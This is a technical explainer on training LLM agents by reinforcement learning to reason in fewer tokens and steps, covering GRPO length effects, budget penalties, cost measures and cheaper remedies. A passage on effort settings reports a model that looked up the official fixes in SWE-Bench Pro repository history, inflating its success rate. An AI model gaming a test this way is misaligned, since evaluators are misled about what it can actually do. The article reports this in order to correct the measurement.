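# Training LLM agents by reinforcement learning to reason and plan in fewer steps without losing task success

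## What LLM agents spend on thinking, and how reinforcement learning shapes it

An LLM agent is a large language model that works on a task by repeatedly acting in an environment and reading the result. The environment may be a web browser, a code terminal, a set of apps or a text game. Most current agents also write private text before they act, in which they list options, make a plan and check what they have just read. This text is made up of reasoning tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An agent's deliberation is all the reasoning and planning it does in one attempt at a task.

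People want less deliberation because every token costs money and keeps the user waiting. Some deliberation is also overthinking, which is reasoning that adds expense and delay without improving the result, or that makes the result worse. Zhu and Li (2025), in *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, describe long, redundant chains of reasoning even for trivial questions.

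Much of the long reasoning in today's models came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the attempts that score well more likely. Reinforcement learning can also shorten reasoning. Its effect depends on where an agent uses computation and on what exactly the training reinforces.

### One errand, step by step

In ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household, an agent might have to examine a sheet of paper under a desk lamp. The game opens with an observation, a line of text that lists the furniture in the room. The agent reasons that it needs the paper first, that paper tends to lie on tables, and that the lamp can wait. It then acts by writing a command such as "go to coffeetable 1". The game returns a new observation, which lists some paper on the table. The agent picks up the paper, reasons about where lamps usually stand, walks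 to the desk and switches the lamp on.

A step is one model output together with the environment's reply. Reading the record of what has happened so far uses input tokens, and more of them at every step because the record keeps growing. Reasoning uses reasoning tokens, the command uses a few more tokens, and an action that calls an outside program also uses a tool call. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) counts resource use in the same way. Whatever the model writes in a turn, including its thinking, counts as one step, its length in tokens, and as many calls as the program actually executes. An agent can use less of one resource by using more of another, for instance by packing several calls into a single step. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a coarser distinction, between internal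 budgets for the agent's own computation and external budgets for its actions.

In the notation of *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), an agent at step t has a history h_t = (x, o_1, a_1, …, o_t), where x is the task, the o's are observations and the a's are actions. The agent draws its next action from a probability distribution π(a_t | h_t), called its policy, and the environment returns the next observation, o_{t+1}. After at most T steps, a checker scores the rollout, which is the whole record from the first observation to the last action.

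The practice of reasoning between actions goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which added a free-text "thought" to the actions an agent can take. A thought doesn't change the environment or return an observation, but it becomes part of the text the model reads from then on. The main results involved no training, only prompting PaLM-540B, a Google model, with a few worked examples. In question answering, the model wrote a thought before every action. In ALFWorld and in WebShop, a simulated online shop, thoughts were sparse and the model itself placed them.

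ReAct's gains varied with the task. In ALFWorld, the best ReAct prompt solved 71% of games, against 45% for the best prompt without thoughts. In WebShop, the success rates were 40% and 30%. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each draw on several Wikipedia articles, ReAct got 27.4% right, against 25.7% for acting alone and 29.4% for reasoning with no lookups. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later disputed the cause of the gains. In its tests, success in tasks such as ALFWorld came from worked examples that closely resembled the task at hand, not from interleaving thought and action. It is therefore not clear how much the thoughts contributed to the results.

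### What the training reinforces

ReAct elicits reasoning with a prompt, whereas reinforcement learning trains the model to reason, usually on tasks with checkable answers. Raschka (2026) explains in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* that a program checks the final answer (a symbolic solver for mathematics, a compiler or unit tests for code) and returns 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. The reasoning that led to the answer is not graded.

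A bare 1 or 0 says little until there is something to compare it with. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the comparison that most of this field now uses, group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The older method, PPO, trains a second model of similar size to predict how well an attempt should go. GRPO drops that model and lets the current one attempt the same task several times. The group's average score then serves as the yardstick. Each attempt gets an advantage:

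advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Training then raises the probability of every token in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for every token in rollouts with a negative one. A clipping rule limits the size of each update, and a separate KL penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model.

Suppose the agent tries the desk-lamp errand four times and succeeds twice. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the mean is 0.5, and the standard deviation is also 0.5 because each reward is 0.5 from the mean. The successes get an advantage of (1 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = +1 and the failures get −1. If only one attempt had succeeded, the mean would have been 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the success would have gotten +1.73 and each failure −0.58. A success therefore counts for more when it is rarer. If all four attempts had succeeded,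 or all four had failed, every advantage would have been zero.

For agents, the same number has to cover many steps. *One Model, All Roles* (2026) describes the common arrangement, in which the rollout gets one score at the end and the advantage computed from it is copied to every token of every turn. If the rollout ends well, an unnecessary trip to the kitchen is therefore encouraged as much as the step that found the paper. Two successes also get the same advantage when one took 200 tokens and the other 800, because the score doesn't favour the shorter one.

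### Why outputs grow when nobody pays for length

Training often changes the length of responses, although this description suggests it shouldn't. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero with rewards for correctness and format only, sampling 16 answers per question. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, while responses grew steadily longer.

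*DeepSeek-R1* presents the growth in reasoning length as an acquired skill, with more reflection and more exploration of alternatives. *Re²* (2026) gives this view some support. It found the same steady growth under DAPO, a related training recipe, and traced it to self-reflection, error correction and changes of strategy. But the model's wrong answers were noticeably longer than its right ones, because many failed attempts kept extending or patching a flawed beginning. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) use "length inflation" to mean much longer chains of reasoning for a marginally better chance of a correct answer.

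Part of the surplus may come from GRPO's arithmetic. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that GRPO divides each response's contribution by the response's length. The four attempts at the errand, with invented lengths, illustrate the effect.

| Attempt | Tokens | GRPO advantage | GRPO weight per token | Dr. GRPO weight per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
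| Short success | 200 | +1 | +0.005 | +0.5 |
| Long success | 800 | +1 | +0.00125 | +0.5 |
| Short failure | 400 | −1 | −0.0025 | −0.5 |
| Long failure | 1,600 | −1 | −0.000625 | −0.5 |

Each token of a short success is reinforced more strongly than each token of a long one, which favours brevity. Among failures, the longer response gets the smaller penalty per token, which favours long wrong answers. Liu and colleagues' variant, Dr. GRPO, removes the division by length. It also removes the division by the standard deviation, because that division gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. (The last column leaves out a constant factor shared by all responses.) In their runs with a small Qwen model, length rose along with reward under both methods. Under GRPO it kept rising after the reward gains slowed, but under Dr. GRPO it did not keep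 growing in this way, and wrong answers on the test sets were substantially shorter. They found the same division by length in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, although the published formula does not include it.

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, agree on the direction of the effect but dispute part of the explanation. They note that a longer response has a larger divisor but also more tokens to add up, so the division cannot fully explain the effect. Their own account of GRPO focuses on the token that ends a response. A negative advantage lowers the probability of every token in the response, including the ending token, so the model becomes less likely to stop and writes more. A positive advantage makes stopping more likely.

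For PPO, they derive the average loss, which training tries to minimize. Leaving out an error term, it is proportional to −R ÷ (T(1 − λ)), where T is the response's length, R is roughly the final reward minus the estimate from the model's predictor, and λ is a setting below 1. When R is negative, the loss is positive and shrinks as T grows. They tested this on four olympiad problems that their model never solved. Every attempt scored −0.5, but the loss still fell as the responses got longer.

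The two accounts differ mostly in what a fix can achieve. If the ending token causes the effect, removing the division by length will weaken the growth but not stop it. The results from Liu and colleagues fit this prediction, but they fit equally well with the idea that some of the extra reasoning was useful, so they don't show which account is right.

*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) provides a cleaner test. It trained a model on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, once with only the positive advantages and once with only the negative ones. The negative ones alone reproduced the early surge in length, which the paper again attributes to the falling probability of the ending token. The surge occurred in the runs that divided by the standard deviation, so the division is partly responsible too. *e3* (2025) found that, on multiplication tasks, negative updates led to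 more checking of answers only where the starting model was already better at checking answers than at producing them. The pressure to keep writing seems to lead to useful work when the model can use the extra length well, and otherwise it may just lead to more text.

If failures lengthen outputs, then training on problems that a model sometimes solves should shorten them. Fatemi and colleagues tested this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with PPO on eight mathematics problems. Across four benchmarks, its average answer length fell from 6,848 tokens to 3,119, while average accuracy rose from 57.0% to 58.4%. Accuracy fell by one to three points on all three mathematics benchmarks, but a larger gain on multiple-choice science questions raised the average.

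Responses often grow longer during training, but not always. When every response in a GRPO group fails, the advantage is zero and only the KL penalty affects the update. When Fatemi and colleagues trained on unsolvable problems this way, outputs collapsed to fewer than 80 tokens. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that answers to a standard set of mathematics problems stayed near the original model's 466 tokens in every run. In audio reasoning, *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports that plain GRPO shrank responses to almost nothing.

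In the most relevant exception, *RAGEN* (2025) trained LLM agents on multi-step games such as Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and their reasoning shrank steadily during training. *RAGEN* presumes this happened because a single late reward rarely distinguishes sound reasoning from lucky trial and error. Training an agent on success alone can thus leave it deliberating too much or too little.

### A cap, a stated budget and a penalty

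Limiting deliberation directly requires a budget, which is a limit on tokens, steps or tool calls. Budgets can differ greatly in what happens when the agent reaches the limit. For example, the errand might have a budget of six steps when the agent is on course to succeed at step eight.

With a hard cap, the program that runs the agent stops it after step six, before it has examined the paper, and the rollout scores 0. With a stated budget, the agent sees in its prompt that it has six steps and, after each one, how many remain, but nothing enforces the limit. If it finishes in eight, the checker still awards a 1. A penalty lowers the reward during training when the agent goes over budget. The agent can still finish the errand at step eight, but it scores lower, and over many rollouts it becomes less likely to go over. A length penalty applies to the length of the model's output, and a cost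 penalty to the resources used on the whole task. The formulas for both vary a good deal.

A cap reliably limits length, but it can also hold back learning. DeepSeek capped R1-Zero's answers at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 training updates and then doubled the limit, and both accuracy and length jumped at that point. A stated budget is very easy to add, but it works only if the model has learned to keep to it. The same is true of effort settings, which let users control how much a model reasons. In July 2026, Raschka counted five or six such settings for each size of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

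Lamb and colleagues compared the three directly, training models of 4 and 9 billion parameters, mostly on coding tasks that involve everyday apps. All the agents could read their total and remaining budget at every turn, but with a budget of 36 steps, the untrained 9-billion-parameter model still solved only 37% of tasks within budget, and the 4-billion-parameter model only 19%. Training on success alone improved on this, but those agents spent about the same whatever budget the prompt stated, and they often overran it. The stronger penalties did better on both the share of tasks solved within budget (within-budget success) and the share of rollouts that the agent itself ended within budget (compliance).

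Capping the training rollouts also did worse than the simplest penalty, which lets a rollout finish and scores it 0 if it went over budget. Averaged over budgets, within-budget success was 7.6 percentage points below the best method for the capped agents and 3.3 points below it for the penalised agents. A rollout that hasn't finished within budget scores 0 under both methods. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the penalty works better because it keeps the over-budget steps in the training data, where a negative advantage can discourage them. The cap does make training faster, because the agent doesn't generate those steps.

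These models were small, and the evidence so far gives only modest support to the idea that a stronger one would manage better on a stated budget alone. Lin and colleagues asked five frontier agents to predict, as they worked, how much more budget they would need and to raise an alarm when finishing looked unlikely. How well the agents did this correlated only weakly, at about 0.35, with how strong they were.

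## Measuring an agent's costs and trying cheaper remedies before training

Anyone who sets a budget has to decide what to count, and the choice can change which of two agents looks more efficient. Output tokens measure how much the model writes, including its reasoning. Steps matter because the model rereads its whole record at each step. Tool calls matter when an outside service charges for them, and time matters when someone is waiting for the result.

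Money puts most of these on one scale. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, add the token bill to the price of every tool call:

cost of a task = token charges + Σ (calls to tool i × price of tool i)

They still set budgets in tool calls because it is rarely practical to specify in advance how many tokens a many-step task should take. So although money is the better unit for comparing agents, it is not always the better unit for setting their budgets.

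### A terser agent can cost more

Suppose input costs $3 per million tokens and output costs $15. Two agents each start with 5,000 tokens of instructions, and each agent's record grows by 1,000 tokens a step. Agent A takes 20 steps and writes 600 tokens at each, while Agent B takes 30 steps and writes 300 tokens at each. An agent reads 5,000 tokens at the first step, 6,000 at the second and so on, so over n steps it reads 5,000n + 500n(n − 1) tokens.

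| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 20 | 30 |
| Output tokens | 12,000 | 9,000 |
| Input tokens | 290,000 | 585,000 |
| Output charge | $0.18 | $0.135 |
| Input charge | $0.87 | $1.755 |
| Total | $1.05 | $1.89 |

B writes 25% less than A but costs 80% more, because the formula's n² term means that taking 50% more steps roughly doubles the amount it reads. At 300 tokens a step, B would have to finish in 21 steps or fewer to cost less than A, so halving the text per step saves money here only if it adds no more than one step.

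Many providers discount input they have recently processed, which is called caching. If a repeated token costs a tenth of the normal price, the two bills fall to about $0.33 and $0.40, so B still costs more, but the gap is much smaller.

Counting the user's waiting time can change which agent is cheaper. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) calculate the cost of waiting by dividing the output tokens by the model's speed and multiplying the result by the mean US wage of $33.54 an hour. At 100 tokens a second, A's user waits two minutes, which costs $1.12, and B's waits 90 seconds, which costs $0.84. Adding these amounts to the cached bills makes B cheaper, at $1.24 against A's $1.45. The formula leaves out the time that tools take to run, which would add more to B's total because B takes ten more steps. It also assumes that the user does nothing else while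 waiting, which is often false. Still, when Sun and colleagues applied it to one model's terminal tasks, waiting made up over 80% of the total cost at every setting they compared.

### Three measures for an agent on a budget

Within-budget success is an average of scores for single rollouts. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, write such a score as

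R = J × 1[total cost ≤ B]

where J is the quality of the answer from 0 to 1, B is the budget, and the bracket equals 1 if the agent kept to the budget and 0 if it didn't. If J is simply 1 for solved and 0 for unsolved, the average of R over all tasks is within-budget success.

Compliance counts every rollout that the agent ends on its own within budget, whether or not it solves the task. Cost per solved task is the total spent on all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of tasks solved.

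The measures can disagree sharply. Take two imaginary agents with 100 tasks each and a stated but unenforced budget of $1 a task.

| | Persistent agent | Hasty agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 70 | 40 |
| Within-budget success | 45% | 40% |
| Compliance | 55% | 100% |
| Total spending | $120 | $30 |
| Cost per solved task | $1.71 | $0.75 |

The hasty agent scores better on compliance and cost per solved task, but it may give up on anything that looks hard. The persistent agent scores slightly better on within-budget success, but that metric excludes the 25 tasks it solved over budget. Evaluations should therefore report the plain success rate alongside all three metrics.

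Cost per solved task also shows how much higher a more expensive agent's success rate must be to justify its price. At the uncached prices above, if agent A solves half its tasks, each solved task costs $2.10. Agent B would have to solve 90% of its tasks to match that.

### Where the money goes

Real coding agents use tokens much as the worked example suggests. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, four times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, where an agent has to fix a reported fault in a real code repository. The average task took about 3,500 times as many tokens as a single-turn coding question and 1,200 times as many as a chat about code. Most of the agents' tokens were input.

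In a closer analysis of Sonnet 4.5, rereading the cached record was the largest expense in every phase of the work, even though an output token cost roughly 80 times as much as a cached one. Output was the largest expense only in certain steps, such as the opening plan. Many of the jumps in cost came from steps that brought in new material, such as opening a file or running tests. Shorter reasoning would therefore have directly reduced only a small part of the cost, and could have saved much more only if it also led to fewer steps or less reading.

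With the same model and task, the most expensive of four attempts cost about twice as much as the cheapest on average, and in extreme cases it used 30 times as many tokens. When Bai and colleagues ranked each model's four attempts by cost, accuracy rose a little from the cheapest to the second cheapest and then levelled off. The expensive attempts repeatedly returned to the same files. Because the attempts being compared were at the same task, task difficulty can't explain this, but an early mistake might, since a run that goes wrong has more to look for and repair.

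Some models also consistently used fewer tokens than others. Kimi-K2 and Sonnet 4.5 averaged over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5, and the ranking of models by token use stayed much the same on the 230 tasks that all of them solved. On the 100 tasks that none of them solved, GPT-5 used less than half a million more tokens than on the tasks all of them solved, while Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more. Stopping sooner on tasks that agents will not solve seems to offer much of the possible reduction in token use.

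### Turning the effort down

The easiest way to make a model reason less is to choose a lower effort setting. Sun and colleagues varied that setting for eight models on two sets of exam questions and two agent benchmarks, Terminal-Bench (tasks in a command-line terminal) and SWE-Bench Pro (repairs to code repositories). They compared costs on the tasks that a model solved at every setting, so that differences in difficulty would not affect the comparison.

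On those tasks, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. The increases for agents were often smaller. As effort increased, GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost on SWE-Bench Pro rose from $0.27 to $1.24, and its model calls per task rose from 14.7 to 28.4. The models did not stop early on easy tasks.

Switching reasoning off could be worse than leaving it low. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 calls per task, against 5.4 at the low setting, and cost 4.58 times as much. Like agent B, this real system produced less text per step but took more steps and cost more overall.

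Models usually solved more tasks at higher effort, but not reliably. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from high to extra-high effort on Terminal-Bench, it solved five new tasks but failed eight it had solved before, so its total fell from 76 to 73 out of 89. But each agent task ran only once per setting, and when Sun and colleagues ran another benchmark four times, such reversals were about as common as chance would produce. A statistical test would be needed before attributing the three-task drop to the extra reasoning.

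Part of the apparent benefit of high effort on SWE-Bench Pro came from looking up the answer. The repositories' history contained the official fix, and GPT-5.6 Sol read it on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high. When the history was removed and network access restricted, its success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. High effort also led to more checking, whether the models failed a task at both the lowest and highest effort or passed it at both.

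A cap on thinking can also fail because the model never reaches it. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, had coding agents write programs for simulated robots and revise them after feedback. They capped Claude Opus 5 at 32,000 thinking tokens in some runs and 4,000 in others, and could not tell the sessions apart. The cap applied to each request separately, and the model used a median of only 420 thinking tokens a turn under the larger cap and 387 under the smaller.

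The two groups' success rates nevertheless differed. The runs with the larger cap began at 41% and reached 81% after two rounds of feedback, while those with the smaller cap began at 57% and reached 74%. Chen and colleagues treat them as repeated samples of the same model, so the gaps indicate how much such results vary by chance. Someone who compared only the caps and the scores could easily have concluded that the caps affected success.

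They also found almost no relation between thinking and improvement across their ten agent settings, with a rank correlation of 0.09. DeepSeek V4 used 69,200 thinking tokens per feedback round and gained 6 points, while GPT-6 Sol used 3,200 and gained 20. These are different models, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if one of them thought less.

The evidence that too much reasoning harms agents is mostly correlational. In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) scored 4,018 records of software tasks for how much the model reasoned instead of acting. Models resolved fewer issues when their scores were higher, and models trained to reason scored nearly three times as high as the others. Hard tasks may well cause both the long reasoning and the failures, so the correlation alone doesn't show that the reasoning caused the failures.

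Their more practical result came from generating two solutions per task at low effort and keeping the one with the lower overthinking score. This resolved 27.3% of issues, close to the high-effort result, for 43% less money. The saving came from choosing between two low-effort attempts, and a second attempt can help even if nobody knows why the first went wrong.

### What agents know about their own spending

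An agent that could predict its token use might be able to limit it. Bai and colleagues let their agents inspect the repository, then asked them to estimate how many tokens the repair would take. The estimates were consistently too low, and their correlation with actual use was at most 0.39. For two older Claude models, making the prediction cost more than twice as much as the task itself.

Agents' predictions during a task are also too optimistic. Lin and colleagues replayed agents' own rollouts to them turn by turn and asked them to forecast how much more they would need. Underestimates outnumbered overestimates in all 20 model-environment pairs. In failed rollouts, the models still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and this rate fell sharply only in the last fifth.

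Telling an agent what it has spent doesn't reliably stop it from overspending. Liu, Tian and colleagues attached prices to the tools in StableToolBench, a benchmark of tool use, and gave each task a strict limit. Even with an update on their spending after every call, strong models often exceeded the limit because they kept retrying and exploring aimlessly. More advanced reasoning models kept to the limit better, but were so cautious that they solved far fewer tasks than the budget allowed. Lamb and colleagues found that the small untrained agents they tested also often failed to finish within budget.

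An agent can make about the right number of calls and still make the wrong ones. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven models decided whether to search the web before describing a person, place or thing. GPT-5.5 searched for 32% of the items and scored 0.85, the same as with no searches. A policy that picked the better outcome for each item in hindsight searched for 39% and scored 0.94. No real agent could match that policy, because it would have to know the results with and without a search in advance. But the similar search rates suggest that GPT-5.5's main problem was which items it searched for.

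Unneeded searches can also do harm. When GPT-OSS-120B already described an item well from memory, forcing it to search made the answer worse 32% of the time. Wu and colleagues then limited the number of searches by keeping only the first ones each model chose to make. This helped the models less than the same number of well-chosen searches would have.

### Remedies that leave the agent untrained

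A better-written request can sometimes make an agent cheaper to run without any training. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) compared different ways of specifying the same coding tasks and found that careful specification could substantially reduce token use on some of them. It also used a cheap preliminary probe to predict what a new task would cost.

Showing the agent its remaining budget is almost as simple. Liu, Wang and colleagues' Budget Tracker adds a few lines after each tool result with the number of calls used and remaining, and advice on how to act when the budget is high or low. They tested it with Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of hard web-research questions. The last column below divides their average cost by their accuracy.

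| Agent | Limit per tool | Correct | Cost per question | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ReAct | 10 | 10.3% | 5.2¢ | 50¢ |
| Plain ReAct | 30 | 10.5% | 8.0¢ | 76¢ |
| Plain ReAct | 100 | 12.6% | 9.9¢ | 79¢ |
| With Budget Tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 6.8¢ | 53¢ |

With a limit of 10, the tracker matched the accuracy of the plain agent with a limit of 100 and cost 31% less, but it cost 31% more than the plain agent with a limit of 10. Each extra correct answer cost about 64¢ with the tracker, compared with about $2.04 when the plain agent's limit was raised from 10 to 100. The accuracies are close enough for chance to matter, since the 12.6% accuracy has a margin of 1.2 points over three runs.

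With a limit of 100 calls, the tracker raised accuracy by one to three points for all three models on all three benchmarks. Agents without the tracker tended to stop while they still had calls left, so showing an agent its budget seems to help it use the calls available rather than teach it to use fewer.

Other remedies control the agent from outside. Sun and colleagues describe "naive laddering", in which a program runs the task at the lowest effort, checks the result and tries again at the highest effort only if the check fails. Compared with always using the highest effort, the median cost saving, counting both attempts, was 41.5% on the science questions and 15.5% on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, success rose for all eight models, but cost fell for only four. For GPT-5.6 Sol, success rose from 83.0% to 88.6% and cost fell by 17.4%.

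These gains in success slightly overstate the method's benefit, because laddering gets a second attempt and an outside check to determine when to use it, while a fixed setting gets neither. Laddering can't work without a reliable check. The alternative of letting the model choose its own effort from the task description was not consistently better than choosing at random.

A program can also stop hopeless rollouts. Lin and colleagues tested a rule that ends a rollout the first time the model calls the task impossible. It saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed rollouts, depending on the model, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The experiment did not count the tokens needed to ask the model at every turn whether the task is impossible, so the net saving would be smaller. The rule also saves little where failures are rare or short.

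INTENT, a stricter method from Liu, Tian and colleagues, leaves the agent unchanged but trains a separate model to imitate the tools. Before the agent makes a paid call, INTENT simulates the rest of the plan as if every call succeeded, then divides the price of each call by its estimated chance of success. A 2-cent call with a 50% chance of success therefore counts as 4 cents, to allow for retries. If the adjusted total exceeds the remaining budget, INTENT blocks the call and the agent has to plan again. This always enforces the budget, and it raised success rates more than the simpler methods they tried. But it requires a trained simulator and extra computation for every simulated plan.

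Tree search spreads a budget over several possible approaches. In *Spend Less, Reason Better* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a model proposes steps, scores how much progress each one made, and picks a branch to extend. The search explores widely at first and increasingly favors high-value branches as the budget runs out. The chance of picking a branch with value V is proportional to V^(1/r), where r is the fraction of the budget that remains. With a full budget, two branches with values of 0.8 and 0.4 have a 67% and 33% chance of being picked. With a quarter of the budget left, the exponent is 4 and the chances become 94% and 6%.

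On questions that require several lookups, this method with a small token budget beat running several independent attempts (parallel sampling) with four times the budget. But the budget counts only output tokens. Bai and colleagues' results suggest that input tokens could make up most of the cost of a long task, so it is unclear whether the method saves money.

The most promising of these remedies may be to write down what the agent repeatedly works out for itself. In *Reason Wide, Not Deep*, Singh, Gautam and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent the records of 35 to 50 training tasks in one domain and had it write a "skill", 40 to 130 lines of advice drawn from the failures. They then added the skill to the instructions of the same model with its reasoning switched off.

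One ALFWorld task was to put a cool tomato in the microwave. Without the skill, the model put the tomato in uncooled, typed "look" twenty times and ran out of steps. With the skill, which included the instruction that "cool" requires an explicit action with the fridge, the model finished in 30 steps.

The results for GPT-5.4-mini were good overall, but they varied by domain.

| Domain | Success with reasoning | Without reasoning | Without reasoning, with skill | Output tokens, reasoning vs skill |
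|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 71.3% | 56.7% | 78.7% | 3,723 vs 832 |
| Spreadsheets | 61.3% | 44.7% | 56.0% | 3,291 vs 831 |
| Telecom support | 45.0% | 19.2% | 33.3% | 2,143 vs 597 |
| Retail support | 35.0% | 32.5% | 40.8% | 1,615 vs 565 |

Writing a skill cost between $1.28 and $2.44. At the example price of $15 per million output tokens, the telecom skill would save enough to cover its $2.44 cost after about 105 conversations, though the agent would succeed less often than with reasoning. Singh and colleagues suggest that skills work where the same procedure recurs and fall short where each case has its own chain of dependencies, which fits the telecom and spreadsheet results. With a second model, Qwen3.6-27B, skills helped in three domains but lowered retail success from 60.0% to 55.8%. The test sets had only 40 or 50 tasks. The coding agent wrote each skill only once, and another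 attempt might produce a better or worse one.

### When training is worth its cost

Training has a large fixed cost, and it saves money only as the agent goes on to do more tasks. It pays if

number of future tasks × saving per task > cost of training

The saving from training should be measured against the best of the cheaper remedies, at equal or better within-budget success. Suppose an untouched agent costs $1.05 per task, a lower effort setting and a written skill reduce that to $0.85, and training would reduce it to $0.60. A modest training run might use 500 tasks, with eight attempts at each and ten passes through the set. Those 40,000 rollouts would cost $20,000 at 50 cents each, before any engineering or testing. Training then saves 25 cents a task and breaks even after 80,000 tasks. Measured against the untouched agent, it would appear to break even after about 44,000 tasks, but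 that comparison includes the 20 cents a task that the cheaper remedies save almost for free.

Only tasks that the agent does before the trained model becomes obsolete should count when judging whether training is worthwhile. Liu, Tian and colleagues argue against training in markets where tools, prices and reliability keep changing, because a learned policy may choose badly once conditions change. Their objection is weaker where the tools are stable, or where the expense comes from habits such as rereading files, which are wasteful whatever the tools cost.

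Laddering needs a way to check every result in use, whereas reinforcement learning needs one only during training, an advantage the sum leaves out. A company that handles a million similar support requests a year and can't check each answer is therefore a good candidate for training. A team that repairs a few hundred varied software faults a month, and has tests that show which repairs failed, would probably do better to start at low effort and try again when a test fails.

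## Rewards that shorten the reasoning in a single answer

Researchers developed most rewards for shorter reasoning using mathematics problems, where a model writes one answer and never acts in an environment. Zhu and Li list dozens of training methods developed up to mid-2025. Most tests of these methods used mathematics datasets, and many used models with only 1.5 or 7 billion parameters.

A single answer is a rollout with one step, so nearly all the compute goes to generating output tokens. Experiments in this setting are therefore quick to run and fairly easy to interpret, but they leave out the repeated reading of earlier context, which takes most of the compute in long agent tasks.

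### How a tiny penalty can have a large effect

The simplest length penalty subtracts a fixed amount from a correct answer's reward for every token. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 minus 0.0001 per token and a wrong one earns 0. A model solves an easy problem in all four attempts, with answers of 1,000 to 4,000 tokens.

| Length of correct answer | Reward at 0.0001 per token | Reward at 0.00001 per token | GRPO advantage in both cases |
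|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.99 | +1.34 |
| 2,000 | 0.8 | 0.98 | +0.45 |
| 3,000 | 0.7 | 0.97 | −0.45 |
| 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.96 | −1.34 |

With the larger penalty, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.112, so the shortest answer gets an advantage of 0.15 ÷ 0.112 = +1.34. A penalty ten times smaller shrinks both the differences between the rewards and the standard deviation tenfold, so the advantages stay the same and the penalty coefficient has no effect here.

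The advantages are also large, with a gap of 2.68 between the shortest and longest answers. In the desk-lamp errand, which the agent completed in half of its attempts, the gap between a success and a failure was only 2. GRPO can therefore push harder for short answers on a problem the model has mastered than for correct answers on a problem of moderate difficulty.

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, worked out a general case. If all the answers are correct and their rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1, the mean reward is 1 − α/2 and the standard deviation is α/√12. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the shortest answer an advantage of (α/2) ÷ (α/√12) = √3, or about 1.73, whatever the value of α. When Arora and Zanette kept this division in their training, answers shrank quickly and accuracy fell sharply.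 Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, had the same problem with GRPO and abandoned it.

The obvious fix is to subtract the mean and skip the division. The extremes in the table are then ±0.15 with the larger penalty and ±0.015 with the smaller one, so the penalty's size matters again. *APR* (2026) recommends another fix, the training recipe DAPO, which discards any group whose answers are all correct. This avoids the problem, but the model then learns nothing about brevity from the questions it always gets right, which may well have the most text to cut.

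A length penalty can also discourage correct answers in groups with a few wrong ones. *DRPO* (2025) gives an example with six answers, where the three correct ones receive rewards of 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2 after the penalty. The third answer's advantage falls from 1 to −0.17, so training makes that correct answer less likely. Li and colleagues, in their work on length inflation, note that this becomes hard to avoid when nearly all the answers are correct, say 15 out of 16, because the advantages in a group must add up to zero.

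### Comparing correct answers with each other

Arora and Zanette's own reward compares each correct answer with the other correct answers to the same problem:

reward = 1 − α × σ((length − mean length) ÷ standard deviation of length) if correct, and 0 if wrong

The mean and standard deviation cover only the correct answers. σ is a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With α = 0.1, the four answers in the table above would score from 0.98 for the shortest to 0.92 for the longest. Because α is below 1, even a very long correct answer scores higher than a wrong one.

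They trained two of DeepSeek's distilled models, small models that had learned from R1's written solutions. Training used 3,200 problems with eight attempts at each, and took about 20 hours. These results are for the 7-billion-parameter model and show accuracy followed by the average number of tokens. GSM8K contains primary-school word problems, and MATH-500 contains harder problems.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
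|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6%, 1,626 | 93.3%, 4,044 | 55.7%, 13,173 |
| α = 0 (no penalty) | 93.6%, 1,346 | 92.7%, 3,340 | 53.7%, 11,725 |
| α = 0.1 | 91.7%, 813 | 92.1%, 2,824 | 51.3%, 10,893 |
| α = 0.2 | 88.9%, 249 | 88.3%, 1,978 | 53.3%, 9,209 |
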